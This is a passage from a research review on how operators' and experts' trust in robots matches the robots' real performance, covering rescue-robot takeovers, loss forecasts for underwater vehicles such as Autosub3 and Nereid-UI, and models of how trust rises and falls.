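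The lesson holds less well for narrow passages, hazards that the sensors can't detect and searches under time pressure. The operators partly recognised this. The one most impressed still advised watching robots closely in narrow gaps and taking over there when necessary. That advice is better than a general rule to trust the autonomy more, because it distinguishes between conditions. An operator who applied the general rule would correct his undertrust on easy ground but might overtrust the robots in the passage that stopped them in mission 6.

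Other teams in the competition also found that a few interventions could matter greatly. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute final run with four robots in which the supervisor took direct control only to launch the robots and to intervene five times. The paper calls such interventions, which included driving a robot through fog, crucial to the team's exploration and final performance. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a system designed to run with very little human input. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. Neither team repeated its run without the supervisor, so these accounts can't show what the robots would have achieved alone.

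### How far the experiment can be trusted

Robinson and colleagues never asked the operators to forecast a score, which is the main obstacle to using the experiment as a test of calibration. The claim that the operators had underrated the robots therefore rests on what they said after they knew the result. The closest thing to a forecast is one operator's remark about mission 8 that his prediction had been wrong, because he had thought the robots' choice of paths would leave them too little time to cover the course.

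The order of the missions also complicates the comparison. Every operator ran a course with intervention first and then watched the robots do it alone. In the reverse order, operators would have already seen the robots map the course and known where to send them. But any wear on the robots or fading daylight would have made the missions without intervention look worse. The order also makes it hard to say what changed the operators' minds. They might have gained confidence from watching, from another half hour with the system, or from discussing each run in the interview straight afterwards.

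Both operators also belonged to the team that developed the system. They knew it far better than a fire service would know a robot it had bought, and they may have wanted the autonomy to look good. One of them mentioned that helping to set up the experiment added to his stress. With only two operators, the effects of long experience can't be separated from personal style. The results are still useful because few studies in this field observe experts with real robots, but they are closer to two detailed case histories than to a measurement of how skilled operators behave in general.

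### How experience changes the timing of a takeover

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different amounts of experience in a simulator with the same autonomy software. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in AI or robotics but were new to the simulator, and 5 were experienced.

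All participants watched the same recordings of a tracked robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got into trouble at a place the researchers had chosen, such as a dead end or a steep slope. They could place one waypoint per tunnel, whenever they thought the robot needed it. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

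Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover. With waypoints from experienced and intermediate participants, the robot covered more ground than it did alone or with a novice's help. Novices' waypoints made no significant difference compared with no intervention, and some made the robot do worse.

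Even experienced people could make the robot perform worse by intervening. In the third tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than it did after human intervention. Its real mistake came late in the run, when it went back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and anyone who had already placed a waypoint no longer could. After the second tunnel, an experienced participant said that if they had been more patient, the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task.

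Jiang and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Among the 19 who answered, novices averaged 7.0, the intermediate group 4.2 and experienced participants 6.8. The novices were about as confident as the experienced group, although on average their help was no better than no help. The question was about participants' own skill rather than the robot's, but someone who overrates their own waypoints has a reason to take over from a robot that is doing well.

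This study can show whether people step in too early, but not whether they step in too often, because everyone had one intervention per tunnel. The experienced group was also very small. The analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although they came from 27 people, so the differences between groups are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

Its results are compatible with those from Brisbane, because experienced people may wait longer than novices and still step in sooner than they need to, which is what the two Brisbane operators came to believe about themselves. *I call shotgun!*, an older study of more than 100 novices, also supports intervening less. In a real search task, people did best when the robot drove and they gave it only occasional directions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated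 robots while the robots learned. The people tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled, and their corrections were often inefficient. So people may correctly judge that a robot is in trouble but not help much by taking over.

### When operators step in too late

Operators can also fail to take over when they should. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people, most of them novices, to supervise a real Spot as it explored an outdoor area and to check the objects it reported. Each did three 10-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had hardly moved or had found no new ground for a set time. In the third, software trained on past missions sent an alert when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person could help.

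The robot explored an average of 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with the fixed rules and 678 with the trained software. The trained software also sent fewer alerts than the fixed rules, about 11 per session compared with 17, and participants reported the lowest workload with it. They said alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects. This suggests that without alerts they were missing moments when the robot needed them, which a count of unnecessary takeovers would not reveal. Better-timed requests improved the team's performance, but participants' trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the three sessions. The researchers note that tests with experienced operators are still needed.

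The same study also measured the value of takeovers more directly than the Brisbane experiment, which compared whole missions. In simulation, the researchers replayed 40 moments from robot runs twice each, once with a human-style waypoint and once with the robot carrying on alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with the waypoint. But the waypoints came from a model of the earlier study's 27 participants, few of whom were experienced, so the figure is weak evidence about operators with 100 missions behind them. An average gain can also include takeovers that made things worse. A team with a good simulator could replay its own operators' takeovers in the same way to find out which kinds of ground they help on.

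## How accurate are experts' forecasts of losing a robot?

Experts' forecasts of losing an underwater robot differ widely, and losses are so rare that missions have hardly tested the forecasts. In the comparison with the most detailed published figures, the optimistic forecasts fit the missions' results better than the pessimistic ones, although the researchers concluded the opposite. The robots are autonomous underwater vehicles, which can steer themselves without a cable to a ship. They are useful for studying calibration because their teams, unlike the rover and search teams, recorded the probabilities of failure that specialists had stated before the missions.

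Teams get these probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for questioning specialists. Engineers began using it in the 1970s to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents, which are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths describe the same problem with Autosub3, a 3.6-tonne vehicle that the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designed and ran. The team had no record of a huge number of similar under-ice missions from which to calculate the fraction that ended in a loss, so it asked experts.

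### From a list of faults to a chance of loss

Griffiths and Trembanis, who designed the procedure, split the problem into two questions a team needs to answer: how reliable the vehicle is, and how likely a fault is to end in its loss. The team can answer the first from the vehicle's logs, but the second needs judgement.

The team first listed all 63 faults and incidents that Autosub3 had logged up to April 2007. It then asked each expert how likely each one was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf, which is the floating end of a glacier. The danger from a fault depends on where it happens. In one mission, a network failure made Autosub3 abort the mission and surface. In open water a ship can pick it up, but under an ice shelf it can't surface, and the more pessimistic experts put the chance of loss there at 84%.

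In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) consulted eight experts, none of whom had worked for the centre that ran the vehicle. Their experience ranged from 18 months to 20 years. Each expert judged 63 faults in four environments, giving 2,016 probabilities in total. They also gave their reasons and rated their confidence in each answer.

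Next, the team combined the answers with a linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average. If two equally weighted experts say 2% and 80%, the pool gives 41%. The average is convenient, but it may not match what any of the experts believes.

The last step turns these probabilities into a Kaplan-Meier curve. In medicine, such a curve shows what share of patients are still alive at each point after treatment. For Autosub3, it shows the chance that the vehicle survives to a given distance. The curve starts at 100% and drops at each distance where a fault occurred:

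S(r) = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × … for every fault up to distance r

Here p is the experts' probability that the fault leads to a loss, and n is the number of records that reach at least the distance of the fault. Suppose a log has ten records. A fault at 5 km has a 20% chance of causing a loss, so survival falls to 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. At 20 km, eight records remain and a fault has a 40% chance, which lowers survival to 93%. At 60 km, four remain and a fault has a 50% chance, which lowers it to 81%. The third fault lowers survival more than the first two combined, mainly because so few records reach 60 km. The curve therefore depends most on individual judgements about faults at long distances, which are the ones that matter for a trip under an ice shelf.

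In an ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve, p is 1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. Autosub3 had survived every fault in its log, so an ordinary curve would have shown 100% survival however far the vehicle travelled. The team replaced the zeros with the experts' probabilities so that it could learn from near misses.

The method also assumes that future missions will produce faults at about the same rate as past ones. Brito and Griffiths report 67 faults in about 2,200 km by June 2008, or one every 32.3 km by their count. All those campaigns were in open water, and most were trials that tested the vehicle severely to find its weaknesses. The severe testing might make the curve too pessimistic for a normal mission, while the open water might make it too optimistic if ice causes faults that never occur elsewhere.

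### Why the experts disagreed

The experts' average answers varied enormously. In this table, each figure is one person's average across all 63 faults.

| Environment | Lowest expert's average | Highest expert's average | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 34 |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 31 |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 17 |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 6 |

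The experts were closest, in relative terms, about the most dangerous environment, under an ice shelf. There, the difference between a 7% and a 39% chance of losing the vehicle for each fault could decide whether a mission went ahead. In open water, most faults do not threaten the vehicle, so the experts gave very low probabilities, and the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 30 had little practical effect.

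Brito and Griffiths plotted how often each expert used each range of probabilities and saw two groups, which they called optimists and pessimists. They then built one risk model from each group. Membership changed with the environment, from five optimists and three pessimists in open water to two optimists and six pessimists under an ice shelf. One expert's average forecast was only 0.3% in open water but the highest of all under both sea ice and ice shelves. The grouping depended more on how an expert's answers were distributed than on their average. Under an ice shelf, one of the pessimists averaged 7.2%, while one of the two optimists averaged 20%.

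The optimists sometimes rated a fault as more dangerous than the pessimists did. A line once came out of Autosub3 and jammed its propulsion motor. The optimists put the chance that this would cause a loss under an ice shelf at 98%, and the pessimists put it at 83%. But the optimists gave their fifth most dangerous fault only a 41% chance of causing a loss, while the pessimists gave theirs 73%. The optimists seem to have thought that a few faults were nearly always fatal and most of the others were fairly harmless. If they were right about which was which, their forecasts had better discrimination than the pessimists' as well as a lower average.

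Some of the disagreement had little to do with the vehicle. *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) reports that, when asked about a network failure near a coast, some experts assumed Autosub3 would run aground on a beach, where people could recover it safely, while others assumed it would smash against rocks. Experts who agreed about the robot itself might therefore have given very different probabilities.

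Brito and Chang defend leaving the coast unspecified because currents and tides can carry a vehicle anything from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres, so nobody knows in advance where it will land. But a team can account for this uncertainty by asking separately for the chance of loss on a beach, the chance of loss on rocks, and the share of the coast that is rocky. If the experts say 5%, 90% and 30%, the overall chance of loss is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90%, or about 31%. The team can then see whether the experts disagree about the robot or the coast, and can check the coast on a map.

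For sea ice, the team gave the experts a more precise scene to imagine, with ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick covering half the sea, occasional icebergs, and a ship that could break two metres of ice at two knots. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* proposes a way to adapt those answers to other conditions without questioning the experts again. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each junction. Ice thickness and ice cover enter the network twice because they affect both the vehicle's exposure to danger and the ship's ability to reach the vehicle. The risk should approach the experts' figure for open water as the ice thins out, and their figure for an ice shelf as the ice becomes thick and unbroken.

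The network makes the assumptions visible, so a team can argue about them one at a time, but it does not make the original judgements more accurate. Experts also fill in the tables at the junctions, so a mistake there would carry over into every new estimate.

### Sending Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009, scientists wanted to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to learn how warm seawater was melting the ice. The centre's director, who was responsible for the vehicle, set the highest probability of loss he would accept for each of four plans. The team then compared these limits with the two groups' estimates.

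| Plan | Director's limit | Optimists' estimate | Pessimists' estimate | Monitoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum missions, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum missions, sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| All missions, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| All missions, sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

Even the optimists' estimates were far above the limits. Brito and Griffiths describe two changes that reduced the risk. First, engineers redesigned an actuator (a motor that moves a control surface) that had failed in mission 402, and the team deleted the judgements about that mission's faults. Two of the five faults that the optimists judged most dangerous under an ice shelf had occurred on that mission. Second, the team introduced a monitoring distance. The vehicle would first travel where the team could still recover it, and would go under the ice only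 if it was working properly.

Monitoring helps because faults tend to appear early. On the optimists' curve, survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only about 2 points in the next 70 km. A vehicle that has completed 30 km therefore has about a 98% chance of completing the next 70. The team calculated that every plan would meet the director's limit with the new actuator and the distances in the last column, assuming that Autosub3 also completed ten short test missions without a fault.

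Deleting a fault after a repair is reasonable if the repair works and introduces no new problem, but a team should be careful about assuming this. According to Autosub3's log, before mission 415 engineers replaced a weak rudder actuator with a new design that had never been used at sea. The new actuator overheated, its wiring melted, and the vehicle spent most of the mission going round in circles. The team could have kept some risk in the model for the redesigned part until it had completed enough missions.

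The choice of model also mattered. According to Brito and Chang, the optimistic model informed the decisions to send Autosub3 to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013. For an ice shelf, that model was based on the estimates of two of the eight experts. Those two may have been right, but the director's 20% limit would have had quite different implications if applied to the other six experts' estimates.

There was no sea ice when the ship arrived, and the first three runs under the glacier went as planned. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 km inside the cavity. It was damaged but returned to open water. It had also detected a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists asked for two more runs of about 100 km each under the ice to study it.

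The centre had already lost Autosub2 under another ice shelf in 2005, so the team reassessed the risk before continuing. Three of the centre's experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. The team added their judgement to the model and estimated a risk of loss of about 5% for each new run, or 9% across the two. The director approved both runs, and they succeeded.

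The 5% figure seems to leave out part of the journey. To calculate it, the team replaced the stepped curve with a smooth Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving r kilometres is exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716), and assumed that it would monitor the vehicle for the first 48 km. The curve gives 5% if those 48 km are part of the 100 km under the ice. But if the vehicle travels 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice, the risk is about 8% per run and 15% for both runs. (These two figures are new calculations from the published curve, not Brito and Griffiths' own.) The director might still have accepted 15%, but a small difference in how a team counts distance can change the forecast risk by more than half.

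Autosub3 travelled a total of 510 km under the ice shelf and returned. Its return was only a weak test of the forecasts, because the vehicle would have had an 80% chance of returning if the true risk of loss during the campaign was 20%, and a 50% chance if the risk was 50%.

### The Arctic workshops

The Autosub3 experts answered separately, so those who had imagined beaches could not discuss their assumptions with those who had imagined rocks. In *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments* (Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012), experts instead met at two workshops, one before and one after a campaign in ice-covered Arctic waters. At the first, they agreed on a range of risks for each fault and on how well the proposed precautions would work. At the second, they compared the predictions with the new data and revised their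 estimates with Bayes' rule.

Discussion among experts can reveal misunderstandings that averaging their forecasts would hide. It can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as junior experts deferring to a senior one. A team can reduce this risk by recording each expert's private answer before the discussion and asking again afterward.

Brito and colleagues report a maximum error of 9% between the predicted and the actual risk. This is encouraging, but the paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the 9% is in percentage points or relative to the prediction. If the experts predicted a 10% risk, a maximum error of 9 percentage points would put the actual risk between 1% and 19%, while a maximum error of 9% of the prediction would put it between 9.1% and 10.9%.

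The "actual risk" must also be an estimate. After a campaign, a team knows which faults occurred and whether the vehicle came back, but it can't observe the probability of losing it. If the second workshop's experts helped to produce the estimate, the 9% partly measures how consistent their own judgments were. A small error would then be good evidence that they had predicted the right faults, but weaker evidence that they knew how dangerous those faults were.

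The experts' assessments of the precautions lowered the estimated risk by up to 24%. This reduction has the same weakness, because it depends on what the experts thought the precautions had achieved.

### Nereid-UI and the pessimists' apparent victory

Brito and Chang had a record that was closer to independent. Nereid-UI, an under-ice vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, can work on a thin optical fibre or by itself. In June 2012, two years before its first recorded dives, five experts with more than ten years' experience each met at Woods Hole to estimate its risk.

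The experts had no log of past faults to judge, so they worked from the design. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the whole system back to the component failures that could cause it. The tree for travelling under ice had 113 failure modes. For each one, every expert gave a middle estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for a 20-hour mission, 1,695 numbers in total.

Brito and Chang again divided the answers into optimistic and pessimistic ones, this time separately for each failure. One expert counted as a pessimist about the thrusters and an optimist about the depth sensor. The pessimistic model therefore combines the higher answers to each question, and it is probably more pessimistic than any of the five experts. The study compares two ways of combining answers, so it can't show whether pessimistic people forecast better than optimistic ones.

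With the middle estimates, the optimistic model gave a 55% chance of losing the vehicle in a 20-hour mission under ice, and the pessimistic model gave 91%. More than half of the optimists' risk came from the vehicle getting stuck under the ice and the optical fibre failing. The pessimists also saw large risks elsewhere, such as a 26% chance that a watertight housing would flood, which the optimists put at 0.1%.

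Most of Nereid-UI's dives were much shorter than 20 hours, so Brito and Chang converted the estimates to five hours by assuming a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the chance of surviving five hours is the fourth root of the chance of surviving 20. The optimists' estimate became an 18% chance of loss in five hours, and the pessimists' became 45%. Across 16 dives, the optimists would expect about 13 successes and the pessimists about 9.

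Nereid-UI made 16 dives between 2014 and 2016, and Brito and Chang count 15 as successes. Fifteen is closer to 13 than to 9, but their test used 6 as the observed number of successes. They got 6 by calculating the probability of exactly 15 successes in 16 dives when the success rate is 15/16, which is 0.38, then multiplying it by 16 and rounding. Six is closer to 9 than to 13, so the pessimists' forecast appeared more accurate.

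This step is a mistake because 0.38 is the chance of one particular result, so multiplying it by the number of dives does not give a number of successes. The same procedure would turn a record of 8 successes in 16 dives into 3. It would also count against a forecaster who had correctly predicted 15 successes.

Brito and Chang used a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones. A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They obtained 20.1 for the optimists and 2.3 for the pessimists, so only the optimists' forecasts differed significantly from the observed counts. With 15 successes and 1 failure as the observed counts, the values are 1.6 and 9.1, so only the pessimists' forecasts differ significantly.

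A chi-square test is unreliable when expected counts are as small as 3, so calculating the probabilities directly is better. The last four rows of this table are calculated from Brito and Chang's numbers and do not appear in their paper.

| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss in 20 hours | 55% | 91% |
| Chance of loss in 5 hours | 18% | 45% |
| Expected successes in 16 five-hour dives | 13.1 | 8.8 |
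| Chance of at least 15 successes | 19% | 0.1% |
| Expected losses in the 54.75 hours logged | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Chance of no loss in the 54.75 hours logged | 11% | 0.1% |

A record at least as good as Nereid-UI's would occur about one time in five if the optimists were right and about one time in a thousand if the pessimists were right, so the record fits the optimists' forecasts much better.

Calculating by hours is fairer than calculating by dives because the dives varied from half an hour to almost 12 hours, apart from one aborted dive logged at zero. Sixteen five-hour dives would have lasted 80 hours, about 25 hours more than the vehicle spent in the water.

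The one unsuccessful dive was probably not a failure in the sense the experts were asked about. In the slides for their talk, Brito and Chang define failure as the loss of the vehicle, which a fault may or may not cause. The unsuccessful dive seems to have been one in May 2016 that was aborted because of a software configuration error, and the vehicle dived again that September. So Nereid-UI was never lost in these 16 dives, and both models probably overestimated the danger. The optimists' lower bounds fit better than their middle estimates, because the lower bounds imply only 0.7 expected losses and about an even chance of none.

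The 55 hours without a loss do not prove that the vehicle was safe under ice. Even the optimists' lower bound implies a 23% chance of losing it in a 20-hour mission, and a vehicle with that risk could well survive 55 hours.

The dives were also easier than the mission the experts had in mind. Four were half-hour tests of launching and recovering the vehicle, and others were for developing the technology. Leaving out the short dives makes little difference, because seven dives of at least five hours account for 46 of the 55 hours. For those seven, the optimists would expect 1.8 losses and the pessimists 5.5. But the dive table does not list how many of those hours the vehicle spent under ice. If it was only 12, the pessimists would expect 1.4 losses and about a one-in-four chance of none, so the record would be only mild evidence against them.

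Assuming a constant failure rate probably made the pessimists' forecast look more accurate. Autosub3's faults were concentrated early in its missions, and if Nereid-UI's were too, a five-hour dive would carry more than a quarter of the risk of a 20-hour one. The pessimists' forecast for a five-hour dive would then be worse than 45%, and further from what happened.

The University of Southampton's entry for the paper, Brito (2018), lists no correction and repeats both the original conclusion and the advice that teams should use the pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments. A team may have good reason to follow this advice, since it can repeat a cautious mission but can't recover a lost vehicle. But that reason concerns the consequences of a mistake, and the Nereid-UI record does not show that the pessimistic experts were more accurate.

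Following the advice can also stop owners from launching at all. An owner who would accept a 10% or 20% risk for a whole campaign, as the director did for Autosub3, would not launch a vehicle with an estimated 45% chance of loss on each five-hour dive. The 16 dives would never have taken place, and nobody would have discovered that the estimate was too high. It would be better to make the forecast as accurate as possible and state the required safety margin separately. The director's limits for Autosub3 did this by setting how much risk he would accept without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

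### Checking the forecasts without losing a vehicle

Teams hope to lose few robots, so they need other results to check experts' forecasts against. They could use component failures, which experts also forecast for Nereid-UI. The pessimists' 26% chance of a flooded housing in a 20-hour mission implies 0.8 floods over 54.75 hours, while the optimists' 0.1% implies almost none. Results for one component would prove little, but results for 113 could show fairly quickly whether a group's estimates were too high and which parts of the vehicle it understood worst. Brito and Chang compared only the outcomes of whole dives.

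A team can also test experts before the vehicle enters the water by asking seed questions whose answers only the organisers know. If an expert's ranges should contain the true answer nine times in ten but do so only five times in ten, the expert is overconfident, and the team can give that expert's forecasts less weight. Brito and Chang put ten such questions to the Nereid-UI experts and planned to study the results later, but their 2018 comparison gave all five experts equal weight. Ten questions are enough to identify an expert who is badly overconfident, but are less useful for choosing between two fairly good ones. Skill at the seed questions also may not carry over to judging a new vehicle under ice.

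## What moves an operator's trust towards the robot's real performance?

Watching a robot succeed and fail usually moves an operator's trust in the right direction, but that trust may never match the robot's real success rate. In controlled experiments, most people react more strongly to a failure than to a success, and they apply what they learn to tasks that look similar. Researchers have tried to improve on experience alone by having the robot report its own chances of success, by giving people measured success rates, and by training them. Some of these methods changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the robot. Nearly all the participants were new to the robot or the task, so expert teams may react differently.

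### What one success or failure does to trust

A single trust rating taken at the end of a mission does not show how trust changed during the mission. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) warn that such a rating can also depend too much on what happened first or last.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from an experiment that collected trust ratings far more often, after each of 100 trials. Thirty-nine people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones raised an alert when their software detected a threat, and their reliability was 70%, 80% or 90%. Participants were 24 years old on average and had to practise with the joystick first, so they were novices at this task.

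Guo and Yang describe a person's trust with two running totals. One total, α, stands for evidence that the robot works, and the other, β, for evidence that it doesn't:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount s to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount f to β. The starting totals represent what the person expects before seeing the robot do anything. (In mathematical terms, α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average.)

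Suppose a rover operator starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so trust is 60%. Each success adds 2 to α and each failure adds 5 to β, the same ratio Guo and Yang use in one of their illustrations. This table shows how the next drive changes the operator's trust at three points in the rover's service life.

| Record so far | Trust before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drives | 60% | 67% | 40% |
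| 8 successes, 2 failures | 61% | 63% | 54% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 61% | 62% | 60% |

A failure on the first drive causes a drop of 20 percentage points, while the same failure on the 101st causes a drop of about 1. The participants' ratings followed a similar pattern. Most varied at first and then settled, and for most people a failure changed the rating more than a success did.

The stronger reaction to failure applies mainly to people who already trust the robot. If the operator in the example had started at 30%, with α = 3 and β = 7, a success would have raised trust by 12 points and a failure would have lowered it by 10.

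The model predicted the participants' later ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its predictions were helped by using each person's ratings from the first 10 trials and from every tenth trial after that. The model was a poor fit for four participants who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and for others who kept changing their ratings widely instead of settling.

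### Why settled trust can still be wrong

Guo and Yang show that trust in their model settles after many trials, but the level where it settles is usually not the robot's success rate. If the robot succeeds at a constant rate r, trust approaches this value:

long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With the weights from the example, an operator's trust would settle at 62% for a rover that succeeds 80% of the time, and at 78% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. More experience would not close the gap. Trust reaches the true success rate only if successes and failures have equal weight.

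This shows why a stable rating is poor evidence of calibration. It does not prove that the participants undertrusted the drones by a similar amount, because they gave ratings, not probabilities. A person might rate trust at 62% because a missed threat would be serious, while knowing that the drones are right 80% of the time. A team whose operators' ratings level off still has to compare the operators' expectations with the robot's results.

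In the model, an early failure causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a later one, but it has no larger effect in the long run. After 8 successes and 2 failures, trust is 61% whether the failures came first or last. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure by a robot that guided people, but we can't infer from a loss in the next round how long the effect lasts. An early failure could still do lasting damage if the operator stops using the robot and so never sees it succeed, which is known as the hot stove effect.

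After long experience with a robot, modelled trust adjusts slowly when the robot's performance changes. Suppose the rover's success rate falls from 80% to 40% after 100 drives because a motor has worn out. After 20 more drives, 8 of them successful, modelled trust is still 53%, a drop of only 9 points. Guo and Yang list the model's assumption that the robot's ability stays constant as a limitation.

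Takeovers complicate this kind of learning because the operator doesn't see whether the robot would have succeeded. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a similar model for a robot that clears a table and treats human intervention as a third outcome, alongside success and failure. Trust rose when people let the robot act and it succeeded, and fell when the robot failed.

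Team members also learn from each other. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams with several people and several robots, applies the same arithmetic to a colleague's opinion, which each person compares with their own earlier trust. It assumes that colleagues are honest and express their trust as a single number. The Mars rover teams tell each other much more, including which slope caused the trouble and why. Adding up colleagues' trust numbers could also count one bad drive twice.

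### Apologies

Trust can recover after a failure without any new evidence that the robot works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a real four-legged robot in a laboratory. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall and counted the bricks left in a store. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

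Trust, measured with a 14-item questionnaire, fell sharply after failures. An apology produced a recovery of 44% in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from answers to questions about interaction and communication, and ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly.

The timing of an apology matters too, at least in simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons to trust the robot with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. All of these could restore trust if the robot used them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it used them immediately after the mistake.

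Researchers call this trust repair, but it may make calibration worse. An apology does not improve the robot's ability to find bricks, so if trust fell to the right level after the failure, winning back 44% of the loss creates overtrust. An explanation is more useful if it tells the operator what went wrong and whether anyone has fixed it, because that helps the operator judge how the robot will perform on the next attempt.

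### Following a robot that has just failed

In one experiment, people followed a robot in an apparent emergency even after seeing it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how volunteers first followed a real guide robot to a meeting room. The robot did this simple job badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way to an exit. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

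In further small trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The study measured people's behaviour, which does not show what they expected of the robot. Some may have thought that finding a meeting room and knowing the emergency exits were separate skills. Others may have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot in the building had checked it. A few might have suspected that the smoke was part of an experiment and so seen no danger in following the robot. In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's announcement, one of the researchers acknowledged, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

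The result is more surprising because Robinette and his colleagues had found in earlier simulated evacuations that one mistake could greatly reduce trust in a robot, and people often stopped following it. With a physical robot, smoke and an alarm, people kept following after the robot made a mistake. A simulation can therefore mislead researchers even about the direction of a reaction, so a team should not assume that its operators will react in the field as they did at a screen.

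A rover driver's situation is quite different from that of the volunteers, who were in apparent danger, had no responsibility for the robot and had known it for only a few minutes. But the experiment shows that people can watch a robot fail and still rely on it as much as before, so a team can't assume that seeing a failure will make operators suitably careful.

### How trust spreads from one task to another

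People extend their trust in a robot to tasks that seem similar to those they have seen it do. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of this with 32 people recruited at a university. The participants watched a real Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with an arm, pick up objects and navigate a room. They also sat in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car that parked and dealt with junctions. In each setting, they saw the robot either succeed at two tasks or fail at both. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it to do three other tasks.

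For the household robot, people's trust in an unseen task differed from their trust in the tasks they had watched by an average of 0.28 points when the unseen task was in the same category, and by 1.78 points when it was in the other category. So people who saw the robot pick up a bottle drew firm conclusions about it picking up a can, but much weaker ones about it walking to the door.

After successes, trust spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving simulation, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the watched one by 1.25 points if the unseen task was easier, and by 2.43 points if it was harder. For the household tasks, the average differences were 0.5 and 2.0. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its figure and the driving results make the direction clear.) After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but this result was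 not statistically significant.

Soh and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the robot overall. These general scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. The general score therefore accounted for almost 90% of the variation between people in the first case, but only 25% to 36% in the second. This makes a general questionnaire a poor guide to what an operator expects of the robot in a different kind of task.

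This way of generalising is sensible, but it helps calibration only if tasks that look alike to the operator are also alike for the robot. Two patches of sand can look identical but differ greatly in strength. The operator's sense of which tasks are harder can also mislead. A tracked robot might climb rubble that a person would avoid, then stop in front of tall grass because its sensors register the grass as a wall. An operator who assumed that grass was easier than rubble would overtrust the robot in grass.

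People also carry beliefs about a robot's intentions from one task to another. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. Players could let the drone choose where to go or use points to take over. The drone first searched for targets, and participants saw how it did. They then made similar choices about mapping and fighting fires without seeing any results. Half of them believed another person was flying the drone.

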